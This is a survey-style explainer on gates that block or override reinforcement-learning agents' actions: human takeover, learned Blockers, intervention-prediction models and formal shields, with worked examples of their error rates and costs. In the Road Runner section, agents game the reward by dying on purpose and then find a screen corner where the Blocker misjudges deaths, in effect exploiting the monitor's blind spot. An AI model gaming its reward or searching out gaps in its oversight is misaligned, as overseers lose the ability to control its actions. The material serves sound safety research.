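# Learned intervention policies and human override in reinforcement learning

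## What an override is and how its errors are counted

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. On a physical machine or a live computer system, some of those actions cause damage. One remedy is to add a gate, a second component that either lets each action through or replaces it before it runs. Replacing an action is called an override, and the action or policy that takes over is the fallback. A person who watches the agent and can step in is its supervisor. The simplest override uses a button. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a robot assembly system, the operator's action replaces the agent's for as long as the operator holds the button down. Much recent research tries to automate the supervisor's job, often with a learned gate, whose decision rule is learned from data rather than written by a programmer.

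A robot arm that is still learning to insert a plug often pushes it in crooked and jams it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm on this task with an automatic gate built from one recorded demonstration. At each time step, the gate measures the gripper's distance from a moving stretch of the demonstrated path. If the distance is 2 cm or less, the arm carries out the agent's own action. If it is more, a motion planner moves the gripper to the nearest point on that stretch, provided the point lies ahead, and returns control to the agent once the distance is under 0.5 cm.

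Two centimetres is coarse for insertion work. A tube-insertion task in *UniIntervene* (2026), for example, needs sub-centimetre alignment, or the tube buckles. An arm can therefore be close to the path and still be stuck, so Liu and colleagues added a second rule. If the arm is near the socket and makes almost no progress along the path for 20 time steps, the gate moves it back to a safe point and replays the recorded insertion. After eight minutes of training, the arm inserted the plug in 50 of 50 trials with the gate switched off. The same learning method without the gate, but with 20 demonstrations to start from, succeeded in 0 of 50. The gate's rules are hand-written geometry rather than learned, which makes them easy to understand but hard to apply to tasks where failure can't be defined by distance.

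### The decision process and the gate equation

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s (where the arm and the plug are), a set of actions a (small movements), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

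The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent prefers the quicker route. Two functions summarise what a policy can expect. V is the expected return from a state, and Q is the expected return from a state when the first action is fixed in advance:

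V(s) = E[G | start in s, then follow π]

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Another example from Murphy is a short corridor with a goal at one end that gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, stepping from the last cell into the goal has a Q of 1. Stepping away first delays the reward by two moves, so its Q is 0.9² = 0.81. V has a single value for the cell whichever way the agent is about to step, so only Q separates a good action from a bad one in the same state. Gates that learn from outcomes therefore tend to use a safety critic, which, like Q, takes a state and an action, and estimates how likely the action is to end in failure.

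Now add the gate. Let a be the action that the agent proposes, and let g(s, a) equal 1 if the gate fires and 0 if it does not. Then

executed action = g(s, a) · fallback(s) + (1 − g(s, a)) · a

Since g is either 0 or 1, the sum picks one of the two actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes safety filters in robotics this way. A monitor computes a safety margin for the agent's proposed action. If the margin is above a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

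The same formula covers human supervisors. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, let g be the probability that a person steps in, given the last few states and actions, and write the resulting behaviour as a mixture of policies:

π′(a | s) = g · π_human(a) + (1 − g) · π_agent(a | s)

With g at 0.3, the person's action runs 30% of the time and the robot's runs the other 70%. Some systems instead combine the two actions into one. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends a person's corrections with the robot's actions, and Cao and colleagues shift the weight gradually towards the safe action as risk rises, because an abrupt switch disrupts the agent's learning. Blending works for small corrections to a movement but works badly when the choices are discrete. If one action passes a post on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average hits the post, and there is no midpoint between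 deleting a file and leaving it alone.

### When to step in, what to do instead, when to hand back

Every intervention involves three decisions, which *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists together: when to intervene, how to intervene, and when to return control. For the plug, intervention starts at a 2 cm deviation or a stall, consists of a planned move or a replay, and ends at a gap of half a centimetre. The third decision is easy to overlook in the gate equation, because the equation treats each time step separately.

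A gate with a single threshold would return control at 1.99 cm, and the agent would immediately cross the threshold again. Setting the return threshold well inside the entry threshold prevents this rapid switching. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a robot that asks a person for help when its estimated risk of failing the task is high or the state is unfamiliar. The robot takes back control only when the risk has dropped below a stricter limit and its own proposed action is close to the person's.

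The limit is stricter because each switch adds a delay. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as the number of switches multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the length of an intervention. Suppose a switch takes 10 time steps and the robot needs 50 steps of human control. Ten interventions of 5 steps give a burden of 10 × (10 + 5) = 150, while two interventions of 25 steps give 2 × (10 + 25) = 70.

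The machine also has better evidence for deciding when to hand control back to the agent than for deciding when the person should take over. Before a takeover, it has only the state and the agent's proposed action, but during one it can also compare that proposal with the person's action. For this reason, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a separate function for each decision.

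A slower version of the same decision is when to turn off the gate permanently. In runs that always began from the same position, Liu and colleagues did so once the arm completed the task with fewer than ten interventions. They did this because the demonstration was not necessarily the best way to do the task, and constant correction would have kept the arm following it.

A system is human-gated if a person decides when control changes hands, and machine-gated if a machine does (robotics papers say "robot-gated"). The labels refer only to the timing, so ThriftyDAgger is machine-gated even though its fallback is a human. Lin and colleagues let a machine make all three decisions and kept a separate human override as a last resort. On a USB-insertion task, their system had a human intervention rate of 0.96% and a success rate of 96.67%, compared with 51.68% and 90% for a human-gated method.

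### Misses and false alarms

A gate can err by letting a dangerous action through (a miss) or by blocking a safe one (a false alarm). Cai and colleagues show both errors in a driving simulator, with a gate that requests help when several copies of the agent's policy disagree about what to do. When the car in front turned suddenly, the human expert judged that the agent needed help, but the gate did not request it. Later, the gate requested help on a curve that the expert thought the agent could manage. Disagreement between the copies measures how unfamiliar a situation is rather than how dangerous it is.

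Counting misses and false alarms requires a judgment about which actions were dangerous, and that judgment can come from different sources. In the driving example it comes from the expert, who may be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls an intervention unwanted if the command reflected the user's true intent, a criterion based on what the user wanted rather than on harm. In a simulator, researchers can run the blocked action and see what happens. On real hardware they can't, so misses show up as accidents but most false alarms go undetected.

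Most gates compute a score and fire when it crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, demonstrates this with a simulated delivery drone flying in wind. The drone's gate is a shield, which is computed from a model of the environment and a stated safety requirement. The shield limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits meant fewer violations, but the drone learned faster and earned more reward with the 3% and 5% limits than with the 0% limit or no shield. The 0% limit forced it to fly all the way round a building.

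The trade-off is not always gradual. *LazyDAgger* (2021) varied the threshold for calling a supervisor and found that the supervisor's workload hardly changed over most of the range, then jumped at the lowest setting, where the gate classified a large share of situations as unsafe.

How many false alarms a gate produces depends heavily on how rare dangerous actions are. In an illustrative case, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The gate misses 10% of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones.

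| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

Of the 118 blocked actions, 100 are safe, or about 85%. The false alarm rate is low, but there are 499 times as many safe actions as dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure of such a gate, because this one classifies 98.98% of actions correctly and a gate that never blocks anything would classify 99.8% correctly.

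If a stricter threshold cuts the miss rate to 5% and raises the false alarm rate to 3%, the gate catches 19 dangerous actions instead of 18 and blocks about 299 safe ones instead of 100. Whether one more catch is worth about 200 more false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the gate's score is an accurate probability of danger p, it should block whenever p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the gate should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of danger. By design, most of the actions it blocks will be safe. That is tolerable if each false alarm delays a robot by half a second, but much less so if each one interrupts a person, who may stop reading them.

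The balance also shifts as the agent learns. If training reduces dangerous actions from 20 to 2 in 10,000 and the gate's two error rates stay the same, fewer than 2% of the blocked actions will be dangerous, so a block becomes much weaker evidence that an action is dangerous.

### Imitation learning and distribution shift

In practice the two error rates also change because of how people train agents and gates. Many of them use imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what a person did. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, a person performs the task while a computer records each state and the action taken. Training then adjusts the policy until its action in each recorded state is close to the person's. A gate can learn the same way from intervention data, which record whether a supervisor stepped in at each state and, if so, what correction they made.

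A skilled demonstrator visits only the states that skilled people get into. When the trained agent makes a small mistake, it lands slightly outside those states, where it has no example to follow, and makes a bigger mistake. This is a case of distribution shift, a change in the situations a model encounters after training compared with those in its training data. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers from its first error. On average, about 41 steps go wrong in a 300-step task and about 149 in a 600-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the policy recovered immediately from every error, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6.

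That is a reason to collect corrections while the agent itself is acting, in the states its own mistakes lead to. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that with such interactive methods, the error grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

A gate trained on a beginner's blunders may also be poor at detecting a competent agent's subtler mistakes. Gates have a further problem because each override steers the agent away from some states and towards others, which changes the situations the gate encounters. Statistical calibration does not remove these problems. Conformal monitors use past data to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed warning rate, but the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* points out that it does not by itself prove a system safe under distribution shift. A miss rate of 10% therefore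 applies to a particular gate, agent and setting, and may not hold if any of them changes.

Researchers hold four views on who or what should control the gate. A model can copy a human supervisor, as in experiments on Atari games and in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains a model to predict the probability of a human takeover. A shield can use a model of the danger, a safety critic can learn from the results of earlier actions, or people can keep making the decision themselves. Researchers disagree about what a gate can observe, which human errors it inherits, how an agent adapts to being overridden, and whether gates or people stop more dangerous actions in practice.

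## Gates that copy a human supervisor's interventions

Copying a human supervisor is useful because people can recognise dangerous actions that they would struggle to define in advance. A driving instructor, for example, can see that a learner is about to hit a cyclist, but would find it hard to write a rule that covers every way of doing so. The supervisor only has to recognise each accident as it approaches, without foreseeing them all as a programmer writing a gate by hand must. A learning algorithm can then work out what the blocked actions have in common.

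*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) built on this idea with a scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). Under its safety standard, the agent should never take a catastrophic action, even at the very start of training. An action is catastrophic if the supervisor finds it unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The definition deliberately leaves this judgment to the supervisor instead of a formula.

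An agent that learns by trial and error can't meet this standard alone, because it has to try an action, or a similar one, before it learns that the action is bad. It could practise in a simulator, but the tasks where safety matters most involve people, whom nobody can simulate accurately enough. It could begin by imitating a careful demonstrator, but the reinforcement learning that follows can bring dangerous behaviour back.

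The other argument for the scheme is that the gate can be reused. It sits between the agent and the environment and needs only the state and the proposed action, so it works with any kind of agent. A laboratory testing ten agent designs on the same task could, in principle, collect the human supervision only once.

### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games. Losing at Atari does no real harm, so they chose certain events to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

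A supervisor can prevent all of these disasters at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up just before it reaches the zone, so the supervisor needed no skill at the games. Many other disasters have to be prevented much earlier. When a Pong player loses a point, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames before. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about dangers that only an expert would see coming.

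In the first of three stages, a new agent played while two of the researchers acted as supervisor, with the game slowed down so that a person could follow it. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the supervisor sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a large negative reward. After 4.5 hours, the researchers had a record of states and proposed actions, each labeled as blocked or allowed.

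In the second stage, the researchers paused the game and trained a gate, the "Blocker", on that record. The Blocker is a small neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action and outputs a score p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, where y is 1 if the person blocked the action and 0 if not:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

When the person blocked an action, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

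The score still needs a threshold. The researchers first set it very low, so that the Blocker stopped many safe actions, and then raised it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game. Starting low favours false alarms over misses.

In the third stage, the Blocker took over and stayed on while the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. It had learned when to intervene, but the researchers largely wrote the replacement actions by hand. In Pong the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without the shot. Road Runner has no single safe move, so the agent had to choose again until the Blocker accepted an action. The Blocker always accepted the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent wouldn't get stuck.

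### Results in the three games

With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

To test whether the penalty alone might be enough, Saunders and colleagues ran a second set of agents that had the same human supervision at the start and afterwards received the penalties without the blocks. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. (The Space Invaders agent used a learning method that converts every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of that size.) These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the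 rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games.

To trace the problem in Pong, the researchers counted how often the HIRL agent still attempted catastrophes that the Blocker then stopped, and found about 0.012 attempts per episode. Some of these could have been chance, since the agent picks its actions partly at random. But when the researchers removed the randomness and let learning continue, the rate rose to 0.079. When they kept the randomness and switched learning off, it dropped to 0.003, and with both off it was zero.

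Learning was therefore the main cause. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops getting new evidence that it should. Even after this agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. This is a good argument for keeping a gate on any agent that is still learning. The argument is weaker once training has ended, since the frozen, non-random agent attempted nothing dangerous.

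Results in Pong also supported the reuse argument. The researchers trained the Blocker on one agent's play, then used it with agents that had other network designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and the agents could still master the game. Pong is an easy case, though, because the danger depends on where the paddle is and which way it is about to move, which look the same whichever agent is playing.

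### The Road Runner failure

Reinforcement learning agents often find a loophole in Road Runner. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. Dying deliberately therefore earns more points than progressing, at least until the agent masters the second level, which takes a long time. A perfect Blocker would have closed the loophole by preventing every death on the first level.

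The first version of the Blocker seemed to do this. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few brief spikes, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the usual form of the trick no longer worked, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. The bird looks different there than elsewhere, and Saunders and colleagues presume that this is why the Blocker misjudged it.

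The agent could exploit a mistake by the Blocker without intending to deceive it. It tried actions partly at random and repeated those that scored well, including one that the Blocker wrongly allowed. In effect, it searched for the Blocker's misses, which a test on recorded frames would not reveal.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so much of the weakness had apparently come from a supervisor's slips during hours of frame-by-frame work. They found wrong labels partly by checking frames where the network disagreed with its training label, which takes little time because it directs a person to the few labels most likely to be wrong. Correcting labels can't add examples of situations that never came up while the person was watching.

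### What the supervision costs

The total human time C depends on the time t that a person needs for each observation, the number ρ of observations for each catastrophic one, and the number N of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker.

C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

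The low ρ reflects how bad the agent was at first. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already that careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days

That is 110 days of continuous watching, or roughly 330 eight-hour shifts, to train a network on one strip of the screen. A person must watch a safer agent for longer to collect the same number of near-disasters.

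Checking a Blocker can take more human time than training it. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one catastrophe in 1,000, a tester needs to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. At the labeling speed and ratio of observations to catastrophes in the original Pong experiment, a person would need about 110 hours to label enough play to include that many catastrophes.

Some dangers also occur in places the agent rarely visits. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and ledges, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room where they could fall. Saunders and colleagues estimated that supervision would take a year or more, and at Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame it would take about two and a half years. Blocking can make the problem worse. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to its first penalties by staying to the left of the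 left-hand barrier, so it almost never had the chance to shoot the other two. Waiting for it to move would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

That trick lowers ρ. Reducing t offers limited gains, because people can't go much below 0.1 seconds per observation. A network that learns from fewer examples would lower N, and an agent that seeks out dangerous situations early on, while someone is watching, would lower ρ further.

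Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, changed the agent to one that first learned to predict the results of its actions and then used those predictions to plan ahead. A person blocked its dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, after which a trained Blocker took over. In a small island world where the agent had to avoid the water, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of this data agreed with the person 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on an ordinary agent's play. Over all of training, the planning agent with its Blocker fell into the water 22 times, and the ordinary agent with a Blocker fell in 157 times. In a 4 × 4 grid with patches of fire, the counts were 7 and 54.

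Planning accounts for part of the improvement, since the planning agent had only 100 and 49 catastrophes without a Blocker. The Blocker behind the 22 failures had caught every dangerous action in its test set, so the test cases probably did not resemble what the agent ran into later. A grid of 16 cells with four moves also has only 64 combinations, few enough for a person to list the bad ones by hand. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) later trained several Blockers from different starting weights to measure how uncertain their joint judgment was.

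### Learning from the moments when nobody steps in

The Blocker treats the supervisor's decisions as labels, so a blocked action counts as dangerous and an allowed one as safe. But a person watching a robot arm may let a clumsy movement pass because correcting it isn't worth the trouble. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) explicitly models when a person intervenes, and uses that model to learn from every time step, including those where the person did nothing.

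Their example is a household robot whose arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Whether a person takes over depends on what they expect the robot to do, how bad the result would be, and how much effort it takes to intervene. With a plastic jar, they may let it go. The model puts these factors into one equation:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Here a_h is the action the person would take, a_r is what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of intervening. Q is the expected return, as before. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. This is a probit model.

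Suppose c is 1. If the person's action is better than the robot's expected action by 2 points, as it might be for the glass jar, the chance of an intervention is Φ(1), or 84%. If the difference is 0.5, for the plastic jar, the chance is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If the controller is across the room and c is 3, the chance is only 16% even for the glass jar. On this account, a person's inaction means only that the robot's behaviour was not bad enough to be worth correcting, not that it was safe.

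The robot doesn't know Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık get round this by assuming that the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. The difference between two Q values is then equal to the difference between the logarithms of the two actions' probabilities, because the normalising constant cancels:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

A neural network can output those probabilities directly. MILE trains two networks together. One is the robot's policy, which stands in for the person's policy in the equation, and the other represents what the person expects the robot to do. For continuous movements, the loss has two equal parts:

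J = ½ J₁ + ½ J₂

J₁ is the cross-entropy between the predicted probability of an intervention and whether one happened, summed over all time steps. J₂ measures how improbable the person's corrections are under the policy. J₁ also uses the time steps without an intervention, shifting the policy towards values that make the person's inaction likely.

After training, MILE no longer needs the second network, and the robot runs without a gate. MILE copies the supervisor to improve the agent, whereas HIRL does so to block the agent's dangerous actions. A policy that has learned from corrections may cause fewer accidents, but without a gate, nothing prevents the remaining ones.

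In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with five other ways of learning from interventions, on a lunar landing game and three robot-arm tasks. After 15 episodes, MILE came first or tied for first on all four. The simulations gave MILE an advantage because the simulated supervisor followed the same probit equation that MILE assumes. The test with a physical arm and a human supervisor is better evidence. The robot had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, starting with a policy that had learned from 120 demonstrations but couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods barely improved.

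They also asked ten people to supervise the arm and tested whether the model could predict their interventions. The model did better than a plain neural classifier and better than always predicting "no intervention", which would have been right 60–70% of the time. One stated limitation is that the model uses only the current state, while people often wait to see whether a robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their eight participants tended to step in when progress stalled, which takes several steps to see.

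### A gate that asks for help less as the agent improves

Cai and colleagues developed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) for the driving simulator described earlier. AIM again uses the learned copy as a gate, with a person as the fallback. It calls an expert when it predicts that one would want to take over, and otherwise nobody has to watch.

The prediction comes from a function Q(s, a) that resembles the usual one but contains no reward. Cai and colleagues call it a proxy Q-function. A high value means that an expert would probably intervene. Training pushes it towards −1 for the expert's own actions a_h, and towards +1 for the agent's action a_r in the same state if the two differ by more than a set distance:

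J = E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²] + E[(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²]

The factor f is 1 if the actions differ by more than that distance and 0 otherwise. The last term ties each value to the highest value available at the next step, multiplied by the discount γ. This spreads high values backwards to the states that lead up to a takeover, so the gate can request a takeover before the mistake happens. Without this term, the trained agent completed 57% of its test drives instead of 82%.

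AIM calls the expert when Q exceeds a threshold, which it resets during training so that Q is above it in 5% of the states the agent has driven through itself. As the agent comes to act like the expert, f is 0 in more states, Q values drift towards −1, and requests become rarer. The relative threshold complicates this explanation a little, because some share of past states will always have Q values above it. Shorter takeovers probably contribute too, since the expert hands back control as soon as the two actions are close.

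The methods compared with AIM included ThriftyDAgger and Ensemble-DAgger, the disagreement-based gate from the earlier driving example. In two others, HG-DAgger and PVP, an expert watches everything and intervenes at will. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. The AIM agent then completed 82% of its test drives without help, close to the expert's 84%. The other four agents completed between 58% and 62%. In a simple maze of four rooms, AIM reached 63% and the best of the other methods reached 42%.

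The way expert steps are counted favors AIM somewhat. For HG-DAgger and PVP, every step the expert watched counted against the budget, so those agents drove for only 2,000 steps. For AIM, only the steps under expert control counted, and its agent drove for 7,700. This is fair if an expert on call can do other work, but less fair if each call causes a delay while the expert assesses the situation.

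A more serious problem is that no people took part. The expert was another neural network, and during the initial demonstrations it took over according to the same distance rule that appears in the loss, so AIM learned to reproduce a formula. It is an open question whether AIM would learn a person's sense of danger equally well. The stakes are high because nobody is watching when AIM misses a danger. Saunders and colleagues had already pointed out that, for a new kind of catastrophe, any rule for calling a supervisor must either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching.

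### Predicting when web users will step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected data from real people. Twenty participants each worked with a browsing agent on 20 tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000. Half the tasks came from a standard set, and the participants chose the rest. The resulting data set, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions and more than 4,200 actions, and it records when the user paused the agent or took over.

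People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, kept repeating the same steps, or couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a captcha. They also stepped in when they saw the agent ignoring a preference they hadn't realized they had, such as for a brand of toothpaste. Few of these interventions involved danger, so a model that copied them perfectly would still not be a safety gate.

Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did, how late in the task they stepped in, and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users almost never intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in late and finished the task themselves, "hands-on" users kept alternating with the agent, and "collaborative" users made brief corrections and returned control.

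The researchers then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The main results follow, converted from rates into counts.

| Predictor | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) | Accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
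| Never predict one | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0.000 |
| Always predict one | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma model has the same accuracy as a predictor that never predicts an intervention, and it misses 29 of the 37 interventions. Guo and colleagues report that training improved the model by 61.4%, which is the percentage-point rise in accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3%. The rise comes entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from 188 to 8. The number of interventions caught also fell, from 34 to 8.

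The timing score is meant to be fairer than accuracy. For each real intervention, it gives credit for a prediction at exactly the right step and subtracts a penalty for every false alarm before it, where d is the number of steps by which the alarm came early:

score = σ(hit − 0.2 × sum of d²) / σ(1)

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one false alarm two steps early lowers that to 0.75. The formula as written gives 0.68 to a predictor that never fires, but the reported score is zero, so the actual calculation must include another rule. The gap between 0.303 and 0.293 is too small to rank two models on 37 events. The three commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

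A decision is easier to predict when it comes at a fixed moment. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a model to predict whether users would let an agent access their data. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when its confidence was high. Without any of the user's earlier choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four examples raised this by 10.8%. A system like this could decide the cases where it is confident and ask the user about the rest, although about one in 18 of its confident decisions would still be wrong.

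### How much human time these methods save

HIRL appears to save the most human time. A person supervises for 4.5 hours, and the agent then trains for another 12 to 24 hours without a human. This saving depends on catastrophes occurring early and often, as they did in all three games. MILE reduces the number of corrections a robot needs, but someone still has to watch every attempt.

The same is true of a second method from the group behind AIM, described in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025). It shows the supervisor a forecast of where the car will be over the next second, and applies corrections to the forecast positions as well as the current one, so the agent learns more from each one. With a real person supervising, training took 12 minutes and the agent completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best alternative.

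The table compares how long supervisors spent in control under each method for which this was measured. The last two rows are included for contrast, because their gates learn from estimates of the robot's progress instead of copying a person.

| Method and task | Measure | Comparison methods | New method | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, driving | Steps under expert control | 2,000 (ThriftyDAgger) | 1,900 | Neural network |
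| AIM, maze | Steps under expert control | 2,000 (ThriftyDAgger) | 400 | Neural network |
| Predictive preference learning, driving | Share of steps under human control | 32–69% (six methods) | 29% | Person, watching throughout |
| *UniIntervene*, five robot tasks | Share of steps under human control | 34.3% (HIL-SERL) | 14.6% | Person |
| Lin and colleagues, five robot tasks | Share of steps under human control | 54.03% (HIL-SERL) | 0.77% | Person, as a safety override |

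In driving, AIM produced a better agent with about the same amount of expert time, while in the maze it produced a better agent with a fifth of the expert time. With real people, the one copying method in the table needed only three percentage points less human input than the rival that needed the least. For web agents, the only evidence of a saving is users' own ratings. Guo and colleagues built a version of their browsing agent that asks for input only when it predicts an intervention, and 16 users rated it 5.25 out of 7 for saving them time, compared with 4.05 for the original. The original agent took an average of 117 seconds on the standard tasks and 85.5 seconds on tasks that users chose, but Guo and colleagues give no times for the new version.

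The large reductions in human takeovers on real robots came from the gates that learn from progress. In the system of Lin and colleagues, some form of assistance still controlled the robot for 56% of training steps, but nearly all of it was automatic. HIL-SERL, the comparison method, relies on an operator for the same routine corrections. The remaining human takeovers in Lin and colleagues' system happened mostly early in training, when the untrained arm could get into unsafe states, so a person still had to be present for the most dangerous part.

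## Gates computed from a model of the danger

The Blocker in Pong needed 120 near-disasters to learn from, and the one in Road Runner failed in a corner of the screen where the bird looked different. A shield avoids both problems. Its designer writes down what must never happen and what the environment can do, and an algorithm works out which actions are acceptable in every state the description covers. The shield therefore needs no near-disasters to learn from, and it handles states the agent has never visited in the same way as those it visits constantly.

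A shield can also come with a proof, which tests on recorded frames cannot provide. The proof shows that if the model is correct, no agent can break the requirement while the shield is running, however long it searches for loopholes.

People can also read the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that automatically generates such models for simple grid worlds. The grid's regions and the limits on movement appear as named formulas, and the chances of slipping as explicit rules. A reader who knows the grid can check whether a lava tile is missing, which nobody can do by looking at the weights of a neural network.

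### From a requirement to a list of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to reinforcement learning. The shield is computed from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The requirement can be a limit, such as "the water in the tank never falls below 1 litre", or a rule about timing, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". For the valve rule, the shield has to track how long the valve has been open, so the algorithm adds a counter to each state's description.

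The model can be coarse, leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as where a drone is supposed to deliver its package. But anything that can happen in the real environment must also be possible in the model.

The algorithm then treats the task as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome for the agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how the algorithm works backwards from the set of unsafe states, such as every state in which the drone has crashed. It adds each state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until no more states qualify. The states outside the set are called the winning region. The shield allows an action if every possible outcome stays inside that region.

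Working backwards matters because the last chance to prevent an accident often comes well before the accident. Suppose a car heading for a cliff moves 4 cells per time step and can reduce its speed by 1 each step. Even if it brakes at once, it will travel another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops. With 5 cells of road left, braking can no longer save the car, although nothing has visibly gone wrong. The shield therefore has to brake earlier. It still interferes as little as possible, because it blocks only actions that could lead out of the winning region.

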